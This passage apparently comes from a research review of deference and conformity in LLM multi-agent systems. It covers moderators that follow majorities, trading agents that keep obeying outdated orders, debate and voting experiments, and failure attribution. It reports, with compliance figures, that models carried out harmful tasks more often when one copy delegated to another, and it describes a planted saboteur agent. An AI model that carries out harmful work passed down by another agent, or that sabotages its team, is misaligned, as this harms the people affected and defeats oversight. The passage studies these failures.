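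A film review has no correct rating, so none of this deference counts as an error. A trainee may be right to give weight to an expert's opinion. But the experiment shows that a label can change which of two identical models defers to the other.

### Moderators that follow the majority

A coordinating agent can also defer to the agents whose work it is supposed to judge. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, buyers of a new phone complain that it overheats and drains its battery. Analyst agents, which have read the customer reviews, want to slow the processor down. Engineer agents, which have read the diagnostic logs, correctly want to patch a software bug they have found. A moderator hears both groups over several rounds and chooses a remedy.

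The researchers varied whether engineers or analysts had the seven-to-three majority, and which remedy the moderator's prompt favoured at the start. When the moderator started with the wrong remedy and faced a majority of engineers, it had switched to the right one by the last round in three of four runs. When it started with the right remedy and faced a majority of analysts, it had switched to the wrong one by the last round in all four.

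The moderator therefore followed the majority about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The three engineers had given the moderator the evidence for the bug, so its switches to their side were correct and its switches to the analysts' side were excess deference. In those last four runs, only half of its judgments across all rounds favoured the analysts, so it seems to have resisted for a while. Four runs per condition are too few to estimate a rate.

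Huang and colleagues also had ten agents judge a false news story. Seven searched popular outlets, where the story was widespread, and three checked specialist sources, which had the correction. The researchers report that the group settled on the false version in nine of ten runs, but the agent that wrote the final verdict endorsed it in only six. They did not repeat the test with a smaller majority, so the six errors could have come from the number of agents that believed the story or from the well-known outlets that had published it.

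### Orders that have gone out of date

A reasonable instruction can become wrong as circumstances change. Huang and colleagues tested this with three agents that traded shares: an analyst, a planner and an agent that placed the orders. The agents' main goal was to protect the user's money, and their secondary goal was to follow the user's strategy. In six runs, the strategy was never to sell. In six others, it was based on a mistaken belief that another company was about to buy the company whose shares the user held. The market news then turned steadily against the strategy.

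The agents changed course early in only one of the 12 runs. In six runs, they had an order never to sell. They held the shares to the end in four of those runs, in three of the four trading rounds in another, and in a single round in the sixth. The agents with the mistaken takeover story eventually changed course, but typically after heavy losses, when trading in the shares had stopped or the market had crashed. The original order also influenced the earlier steps. For example, the analyst sometimes described pessimistic news as neutral.

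Given the ranking of the two goals, holding the shares was excess deference. But a user who rules out selling "under any circumstances" has presumably thought of bad news, and many people would not want software to overrule them. The best response might have been to hold the shares and warn the user. The researchers scored only the trades, so a system that did this would have counted as a failure.

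### Subordinates that see only part of the task

A subagent is in a weaker position than these traders because it may never see the information that would reveal a bad instruction. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to Springfield, a name several towns share. On its own, the model asked which town the user meant. When it worked as a planner that passed jobs to booking agents, it picked one and went ahead. No agent in this travel system or in a similar trading system asked for clarification in any trial, even though some booking and trading agents had enough information to notice the ambiguity.

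Each condition had only three trials, and each agent had only one turn, so asking a question would have left it none for its work. Still, the model could evidently detect the problem, and its position in the system seems to have stopped it from acting on it.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 49 harmful tasks that a model should refuse. Each model first worked alone and then as a pair of copies, in which a principal (orchestrator) could delegate to a subordinate (subagent). The subordinate saw the principal's instruction but neither the original request nor the principal's reasoning.

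Four of the six models fully carried out more tasks as a pair than alone, and two carried out fewer, though one model in each group changed by only two tasks. Qwen3-Max rose the most, from 14% of tasks to 63%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose almost as much, from 31% to 78%, the highest rate of any pair. Claude's rate fell, mainly because its principal usually refused to delegate.

Besides adding delegation, the experiment changed the prompt to put the principal under pressure to perform, for example with a deadline. The single agent had no such pressure. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure, DeepSeek's rate fell from 78% to 47%, still well above the single agent's 31%. The pressure therefore explains much of the increase for that model, but not all.

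The subordinate's score also measures whether it completed the instruction it received, which could differ from the original request. The GPT-5 principal passed on an openly harmful instruction in only 2% of tasks, but its subordinate was scored as fully compliant in 37%. Ying and colleagues infer that the principal often failed to remove the harm when it rewrote a request. But in some of those tasks, the subordinate may have completed an instruction that had become harmless.

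A subordinate that carried out a task deferred too much if the harm was still visible, as it was in most of DeepSeek's delegations, because it had grounds to refuse. It had little to question if the principal had hidden the purpose. A reminder to decline harmful requests lowered DeepSeek's rate only slightly, from 78% to 67%.

### How researchers measure yielding to peers

An agent that gives up a right answer because of its peers cannot claim to have followed orders. Researchers call this conformity. They usually ask a model a question, show it answers from other agents, and ask again. The researchers often write those answers themselves, which lets them make every peer agree on the same mistake. The main result is the harmful revision rate:

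harmful revision rate = right answers changed to wrong ones / answers that were right at first

The beneficial revision rate is the share of wrong answers that become right. A model that evaluates its peers' answers well would have a low harmful revision rate and a high beneficial one.

Estimates of conformity vary widely. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. On average, the models switched to it in 13.3% of trials. When the models could reason step by step before answering, the rate fell to 6.7%.

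*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested agents against three peers and found that they switched to the peers' wrong answer 8% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. In a typical question, an agent has to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. It answers Madrid, three scripted peers all say Rome, and the agent answers again. The smallest Qwen model switched 8% of the time when it could see its own first answer, and 89% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "answer submitted". A system that trims an agent's earlier work from its context could therefore make the agent far easier to sway.

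Ni and Zou also examined the internal activity of the models that gave in, using a method that estimates which words that activity favors. The question has an intermediate step, Spain, that appears nowhere in the conversation. In three of the four models, agents that had just answered Rome still showed much stronger signs of Spain than of an unrelated country. When the first answer was hidden, this was true of all four models.

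The premise that led to the right answer was often still active when the agent gave the wrong one, which affects whether such cases count as excess deference. The researchers call it a represented premise rather than a belief because the measurement cannot show whether the agent "privately" disagreed.

### Debates between copies of one model

In a working system, the wrong answers come from the agents themselves. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise, for three rounds in all, and then vote. For comparison, ten other copies revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

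| Model and questions | Right answers abandoned in debate | Majority's answer adopted in debate | Team accuracy, debate | Team accuracy, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 6.9 | 73.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Ministral 3, mathematics | 70.0 | 26.5 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 10.9 | 58.4 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5, college exams | 12.9 | 85.5 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3, college exams | 14.8 | 80.5 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
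| Llama 3.1, college exams | 21.4 | 70.2 | 45.0 | 47.7 |

Debate was less accurate in every row, though the gaps for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. It also used two to three times as much text. Some of the accuracy was lost when the agents voted down a right answer that one of them had found.

Bertalanič and Fortuna call the adoption of the majority's answer "modal sycophancy", but it is an adherence rate that also counts agents that moved to a correct majority. On mathematics, Qwen's agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 6.9% of their right ones. If 60 of 100 answers were right before a round, that would mean about eight corrections and four losses. Listening to peers helped these agents on balance, but revising alone helped more.

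Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their right answers in mathematics, the most alarming figure in the table, but probably not out of deference. They adopted the majority's answer only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed with each other less after debating than after revising alone. The long text seems to have confused them instead.

Another control supports the same conclusion. Some agents received their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen's accuracy on mathematics was 63.2% with the unrelated reasoning and 58.8% with the relevant reasoning. The unrelated reasoning might have contained useful arithmetic, but the result gives no sign that the content of the debate helped.

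### How much of the yielding needs a peer?

The main objection to the research on conformity is that most experiments add peers and, at the same time, put a wrong answer in the text the model reads. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Between each model's first and second answers, they inserted different texts, one of which repeated the line "The answer is B" six times with no speaker.

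| Text before the second answer | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people, in conversational language | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The expert panel appears to raise the rate by 69.1 percentage points compared with the request to double-check, but it raises the rate by only 12.9 points compared with the same answer attributed to no one. Using the unattributed answer as the control therefore removes about four-fifths of the experts' apparent effect. It removes the whole effect for ordinary peers, since numbered people persuaded the models less often than the unattributed answer did.

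The rate dropped to 15.2% when the inserted line named an option that did not exist, so the models were not just reacting to extra text. Paraphrasing the lines made almost no difference. The models followed the text without much regard for whether it was right. Correct answers worked about as well as wrong ones, and with no speaker, the repeated text corrected 63.1% of the answers that had been wrong.

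Even when the text has no stated speaker, a model may take an unexplained line in its prompt as information from the user. In a separate test on two of the models, Hu and Qu labelled the repeated line as an unrelated random string. The label reduced the harmful revision rate from 97% to 52%, so the models still followed the line about half the time.

This objection affects how we explain the behavior more than how harmful it is. An agent that drops a right answer because of a repeated sentence has still followed a wrong input against the evidence, whether or not it was giving in to social pressure. The explanation does matter for the remedy, because if the text itself causes most of the effect, hiding the other agents' names will achieve little. Five agents that repeat one mistaken document may also persuade a sixth as if each had checked it independently.

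The objection also does not apply to every experiment. In the clinical pipeline, the text included the doctor's wrong plan in both conditions, and only the description of the doctor changed. Soffer and colleagues also kept the wrong answer constant while changing who gave it. They told each model that it belonged to Group Blue. The models then conformed to a wrong majority from their own group in 16.4% of trials and to one from Group Green in 4.2%, although the groups were arbitrary. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap, with rates of 8.0% and 4.8%.

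Adding a single dissenter did not reliably reduce the models' conformity either. Soffer and colleagues found that a dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. In the classic experiments on people, by contrast, one dissenter who gave the right answer sharply reduced conformity.

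### Is the model just unsure?

An agent that is guessing has good reason to listen to someone else, so Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how certain each model was before challenging it. They asked every question 50 or 100 times and called the model certain if it always gave the same answer. They then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. The table shows how often the model switched, in percent.

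| Questions | GPT-5.4: all | GPT-5.4: certain | GPT-5.4: uncertain | Seven models: all | Seven models: certain | Seven models: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 17.1 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 11.5 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 7.1 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 20.4 | 13.9 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 16.2 | 29.9 |

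Models yielded more when they were unsure, and in economics the difference was large. But leaving out the uncertain cases lowers the average estimates by only 7% to 20% of their value, because the models were certain about most questions and still yielded on some of them. GPT-5.4 yielded much less than most of the open models, but it still yielded sometimes.

The challenge came from a user, whom models have more reason to obey than a peer. Guo and colleagues also counted every switch, including those from one wrong answer to another, which did not lower accuracy. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer, and some openness to correction is then useful even if this particular suggestion was bad.

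### Cascades through a population

When many agents act in turn, a small early bias can grow even if no one plants an error. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Agents in only some of the populations could see how many recommendations each song already had.

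The researchers ran eight separate populations of 720 agents for each way of showing the counts, and did so for each of 13 models. They compared the results with a population that saw no counts, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is a song's share of the recommendations when agents see the counts, and *q*ᵢ is its share when they do not. If two songs would split the recommendations evenly without the counts, *D* is about 0.02 when they end up at 60% and 40% with the counts, and about 0.37 when they end up at 90% and 10%.

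The counts changed which songs became popular for all 13 models. When the counts appeared beside a randomly ordered list, the average divergence was about nine times that of the human participants in Music Lab. When the list also put the most popular songs first, the divergence was about four times the human figure. Parallel populations of the same model often ended up with different hits. When the list was ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did.

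More capable models herded less. With the ordered list, models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to diverge less (a correlation of −0.85), and GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level. In 15 of 16 cases, later choices in human populations moved back towards the songs people liked independently. The models, including the more capable ones, showed no consistent movement in that direction.

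The comparison with people is rough because the humans listened to real songs and chose how many to sample. No song is the correct one to recommend, so the study measures loss of independence, not mistakes. An agent that has to pick four songs from 48 titles might reasonably treat popularity as a clue. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but did not disappear.

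### From susceptibility to failures

Most of these experiments ensure that the agent receives a wrong input, so they estimate how readily agents follow wrong inputs (*b* in the error-rate formula) but not how often those inputs occur, which also affects the damage.

Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 instructions. In the first, 10 instructions are wrong and the agents follow 80% of them, which makes 8 errors. In the second, 200 are wrong and the agents follow 15%, which makes 30 errors. The second system's agents are much less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but they make almost four times as many errors from doing so because they receive far more wrong instructions.

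The planted inputs are also unusually persuasive. Hu and Qu pushed each model towards its own second choice, and many studies have every peer agree. Mistakes in a working system might be less persuasive, or a later test might catch them. They might also be worse, since copies of one model tend to miss the same errors.

The debates between copies avoid part of this problem, because the agents made their own mistakes. But in those debates, small models answered exam questions without a coordinator. To find out how often deference causes failures in ordinary work, researchers would need traces of that work in which someone had checked whether each instruction and message was right.

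## Do agents make too little use of those who know better?

When one agent knows more than its teammates, the team often does worse than that agent would have done alone. Sometimes the others hear the better answer and don't adopt it. In other cases, no agent shares the facts that would have settled the question, which is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four agents with equal standing and no orchestrator. Each agent first answered alone. The four then discussed the problem for four rounds and answered again separately, and the majority answer from this final round became the team's answer.

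### One expert and three amateurs

Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, a team that has crash-landed on the moon ranks 15 items by usefulness. Lost at Sea is a similar task set on a burning yacht. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong ranking. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the information behind the official ranking.

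The error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position, so an error of 25 on the moon task means that items are off by 1.7 places on average.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

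Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion itself does little harm. The loss appears when three of the four agents lack the expert's knowledge.

### How far do teams fall short?

To compare tasks with different scales, Pappu and colleagues use the relative synergy gap:

relative synergy gap = (best member's accuracy − team's accuracy) / best member's accuracy

For rankings, where a lower score is better, the gap is the team's extra error divided by the expert's error.

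The researchers also gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the team scored 28.0%, while at least one of the four models answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions. The paper reports the gap as (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41.1%, and describes it as the team falling short of its best member. However, no single member scored 47.5%. The strongest, GPT-5, scored 29.0%, only one point above the team.

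| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right | Published gap | Gap to best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 14.4% | 2.6% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 41.1% | 3.4% |
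| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 20.3% | 14.3% |

The range of 6.3% to 41.1% therefore measures the gap between these teams and one that always picks the right member. That standard is very demanding, partly because lucky guesses count towards it. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so at least one of four agents guessing independently would be right 68% of the time. Only the MATH-500 team fell clearly short of the best single model.

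When the researchers told the teams which agent was best placed to answer each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Systems in practical use rarely get this hint, because someone must already know which agent to trust.

### Failing to find the expert or failing to use it

Pappu and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it is told who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far the team then still falls short of the expert's own result. On the moon task, naming the expert did not help, and the team's error stayed about 10 points above the expert's. The researchers conclude that teams fail mainly at using their experts.

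That conclusion fits the ranking tasks better than the benchmarks. Naming the expert recovered 7.0 of the 12.8 points that teams lost on GPQA Diamond, 9.0 of 11.3 on SimpleQA and 12.0 of 16.0 on MATH-500, with losses measured against the share of questions that at least one model got right. On those three benchmarks, teams lost more points because they didn't know who the expert was than because they failed to trust a known expert. One possible reason is that an agent can only accept or reject a short answer, whereas a team ranking 15 items can easily compromise between its members' rankings.

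In the ranking tasks with a single expert, the prompt that named the expert also told the team to use the expert's complete ranking as a baseline, change it only for clear reasons and avoid averaging. Agents that averaged anyway were disregarding an explicit instruction as well as a better-informed peer. A stricter prompt, which told them to copy the expert exactly by default, reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8. That closed two-thirds of the gap to the expert's own error of 13.6, although a team that copies one member has little reason to hold a discussion.

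### A compromise can contain both errors

For each task, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label about 30 conversations in which the team knew who the expert was, to find out what went wrong. The table shows how strongly each behavior correlated with the gap between team and expert. A positive number means that teams that showed more of the behavior tended to do worse.

| Behavior | NASA Moon Survival | Student Body President | Lost at Sea |
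|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert yields to the expert | −0.44 | −0.68 | −0.06 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | −0.57 | 0.20 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

The Lost at Sea figures and the −0.27 are weak enough to be due to chance.

In one moon conversation, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because spacesuits already control the temperature. A non-expert agent called this a valid point but proposed 8th place as a compromise. NASA's ranking puts the heater 13th, so 8th place would add five to the error. The non-expert showed excess independence because it heard the right argument and didn't follow it. An expert that accepted the compromise would show excess deference, since it had the evidence against the move.

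Making every agent more deferential would therefore correct the non-experts but make the expert worse, and making every agent more stubborn would do the reverse. The team needs its agents to defer based on who knows more.

An expert is sometimes right to give way. In the published example from Lost at Sea, the expert agreed to move a transistor radio from 4th place to 6th. This improved the ranking, because the usual answer key puts the radio 12th.

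These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the losses. The teams used different mixes of models, and a weaker model might both compromise more and rank worse. Conversations with more disagreement also give agents more opportunities to compromise. Two people checked the labels in 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of them, though that figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. The stricter prompt is better evidence that deference helps, because the researchers changed the agents' instructions and saw the result change.

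### Does averaging protect against a saboteur?

Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 between team size and the size of this gap. They suggest that each additional agent dilutes the expert's influence. The voting rule may also contribute, since the expert's share of the vote falls from a half in a team of two to an eighth in a team of eight.

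The same dilution may also protect teams from sabotage. In another experiment, one agent received the worst possible ranking and an order to sabotage the team. The teams did almost as well as they did without a saboteur. Pappu and colleagues suspect a trade-off in which averaging wastes an expert's knowledge but also limits the damage from an attack.

The evidence for this trade-off is weak. Each condition had only three runs, and a majority vote limits a lone saboteur even if nobody compromises. The researchers also never introduced the saboteur as the expert, which would be the most dangerous case for a team that had learned to defer.

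### Is it easier to mislead an agent than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, report that agents do not resist right and wrong peers equally. If they did, a designer could simply adjust how much agents listen. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions, saw six scripted peers' answers without any reasons, and answered again.

| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
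|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | not applicable |
| All right | not applicable | 51.5% |

Compared with mixed peers, wrong agreement raised harmful revisions by 47.3 percentage points, while right agreement raised helpful ones by only 18.8.

The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already favored the right answer. That should make harmful revisions rarer and helpful ones more common in the baseline. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder. The asymmetry disappears for Qwen2.5-7B, which wrong peers misled 95.5% of the time and right peers corrected 98.2% of the time. Hu and Qu also found similar rates in both directions in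 their experiment with repeated answers that had no speaker.

Prompting the models to reflect before their final answer made them less likely to revise it, but no better at judging when they should. Harmful revisions fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when all peers were wrong, but helpful revisions also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when all peers were right.

### Facts that nobody shares

An agent can't follow a better-informed peer that doesn't share its information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 tasks in which the shared facts favor a wrong choice and the facts that reveal the right one are spread across the agents.

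In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. They all know that West City has hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has a shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

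Across 15 models, groups reached the right answer in 30.1% of cases after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. The researchers kept most of the tasks only if agents with partial information nearly always got them wrong before discussion, so the 30.1% can't be used to estimate how often ordinary teams fail.

On 18 of the tasks, the researchers also had every agent share all its facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but they didn't know that their information differed, so their low accuracy without this step is largely a design failure. A short procedure, in which each agent shared one or two facts and gave a reason to doubt the leading option, raised GPT-4.1's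 accuracy to 80.0%.

The damage is smaller when the shared facts don't mislead. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) spread reliable facts across several agents in two settings. Task accuracy fell by 6.9% and 12.4%, but the group's reconstructed record of the facts was about 34% worse in both settings. Agents that answered the first question correctly could therefore still get a later one wrong if it needed the missing facts.

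An orchestrator that asks its subagents only for their conclusions, and not for the facts behind them, can miss the right answer even if it follows every conclusion. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that they match, both correctly say 50%, and nobody learns anything. On 60 related cases, combining such reports gave 44 right answers, while passing on the specifications gave 60.

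### When agents hide their disagreement

Agents may also know that they disagree and not say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for a public answer and, in a separate query, a private one. Their mathematical model of a discussion uses three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
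- *a* is how often such an agent's private answer then changes too.
- *γ* is the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents from wrong answers to right ones.

A small minority with the right answer grows if the corrections it causes outnumber the agents it loses, which means (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*. Rearranging gives the rate of hidden disagreement below which such a minority grows:

*c** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

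If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. If dissenters stay silent more often than that, a small minority with the right answer disappears, but the group can still settle on that answer if enough agents start with it.

In experiments with nine models, groups further above their threshold gained less from discussion, as predicted. But making agents always state their own answer helped only GPT-4o mini, one of four models tested this way. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason before answering hid less disagreement, but their private answers moved to the majority's more readily, and switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. But in Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, non-reasoning models strayed 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did, so reasoning doesn't have one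 consistent effect on how much agents defer.

### Right answers lost in the vote

A group of agents can also reject a right answer that one of them proposed. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 propose answers and vote on them. They call this orchestration, though no agent had authority over the others. On GPQA Diamond, at least one agent was right on 95.5% of the questions, but the final answer was right on only 87.4%. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, describe this gap as about 8 points of recoverable correctness that the system discarded.

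The percentages fit a test of 198 questions with 25 wrong final answers. At least one of the four agents had been right on 16 of those 25. Two or more had been right on 5 of the 16, and only one on the other 11. Calling these errors "recoverable" assumes that the group could have recognised the agent that was right, and some of the lone right answers may have been guesses. The vote still got about three more questions right than the best single model, which scored 85.9%.

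In one of the lost cases, the agents had to count how many of six stars a telescope's instrument could detect. Claude correctly answered two, because Canopus would be too bright for the detector. The others answered three, and Gemini's answer won the vote. The published reason for the vote was that Gemini had noticed Canopus was too bright, but Tian and colleagues say that only Claude had taken this into account. It is unclear whether the voters rejected Claude's argument or confused the two answers.

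What voters could see affected whether they backed their own answers or followed other agents. When each answer carried its model's name, GPT-5 voted for itself 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions. When agents could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. These rates don't distinguish good votes from bad ones, and a strong model is often right to back its own answer.

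Debates without a formal vote also lose right answers. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. Depending on the arrangement, 27% to 86% of these debates failed to end in agreement on the right answer. When there was no judge, these failures include debates in which most agents were right at the end but one still disagreed.

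Human groups also lose their best member's answer, although Pappu and colleagues cite older studies in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with LLM discussions of similar logic puzzles. It found that 47.8% of the human groups ended below their best member's starting score, compared with 22% to 41% of the LLM runs, depending on the models. The test is strict because it compares the average final score with the best initial one, so a single member that stays wrong can make a group fail. The LLM groups also followed majorities more than people did and were less likely to bring up an option that only one member had chosen.

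## Can a failed run be blamed on one agent's disregard?

A failed run can sometimes be blamed on one agent's disregard, but a label in a trace is not enough to establish this. The label records that an agent ignored an instruction in a run that failed. To blame the failure on that, we also need to know that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently, which the trace can't show because it records only what happened.

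In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue against MAST and similar studies that someone reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The ChatDev and MetaGPT runs show the problem, since "disobey task specification" was about as common in the successes as in the failures.

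Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Most researchers look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

### The earliest decisive error

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition as follows, with the notation slightly simplified here. A run τ is a sequence of steps, and *Z*(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τᵢ be the run that would have happened if the agent at step *i* had acted correctly and everything afterwards had unfolded from there. The decisive error is then at step

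*i** = min { *i* : *Z*(τᵢ) = 0 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at the earliest step where a correction would make the failed run succeed.

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether its checkout charges the right sales tax. The run has three steps:

1. The orchestrator tells a subagent to compare the checkout with the tax rates in a file from 2024. The shop also has a file for 2026, the current year.
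2. The subagent opens the 2024 file, remarks that it is out of date, and uses the rates it remembers from training instead. Those are wrong too.
3. A verifier, whose job includes checking the rates, checks only the arithmetic and approves the report.

An observer would probably notice the second step, because the subagent was told to use a file and didn't. But the run would have failed even if the subagent had followed that instruction, because the 2024 rates were also wrong. The subagent was right not to follow the instruction, but it then made a different mistake.

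| Step corrected | What would follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator names the 2026 file | The subagent uses the current rates | Success |
| The subagent looks for a newer file | It finds the 2026 file | Success |
| The verifier checks the rates | It sends the report back for correction | Success |

All three steps are decisive, so the definition picks the earliest, which is the orchestrator's plan.

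The first row is correct only if the subagent fell back on its memory because the file was old. If it would have used its memory whatever the file's date, naming the 2026 file would not have helped, and the decisive error would be the subagent's. Both kinds of subagent could produce the same trace, including the remark about the date. To tell them apart, someone would have to correct the plan and rerun the system.

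Which agent is held responsible also depends on the definition. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent has the explicit job of catching it. By that rule, the verifier is responsible for the failed tax review. The same failure can therefore be attributed to the orchestrator under one definition and the verifier under another, while a casual reader might blame the subagent.

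Sometimes no single correction would prevent the failure. If the checkout also miscalculated discounts and nobody noticed, fixing the tax rates would still leave the review wrong. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a correction might fix seven out of ten repeat runs, and the basic definition doesn't specify how many are enough.

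### How often do models find the right step?

Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced 58 of them, and teams assembled by a program called CaptainAgent produced the other 126. Experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The table shows how often, in percent, different methods matched the experts without being told the right answer to the original task.

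| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One prompt containing the whole log (2025) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs (August 2026) | 63.8 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 55.2 |
| EMFA, by Liao and colleagues (October 2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The single prompt was worse than chance at finding the step in the CaptainAgent runs. Methods from 2026 are far better, but they still miss the exact step in about two-thirds of the Magentic-One runs. EMFA leads there by only two runs, with 19 of 58 correct (32.8%) against 17 (29.3%). Liao and colleagues report the best step accuracy on both sets, but *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had reached 55.2% on the CaptainAgent runs two months earlier.

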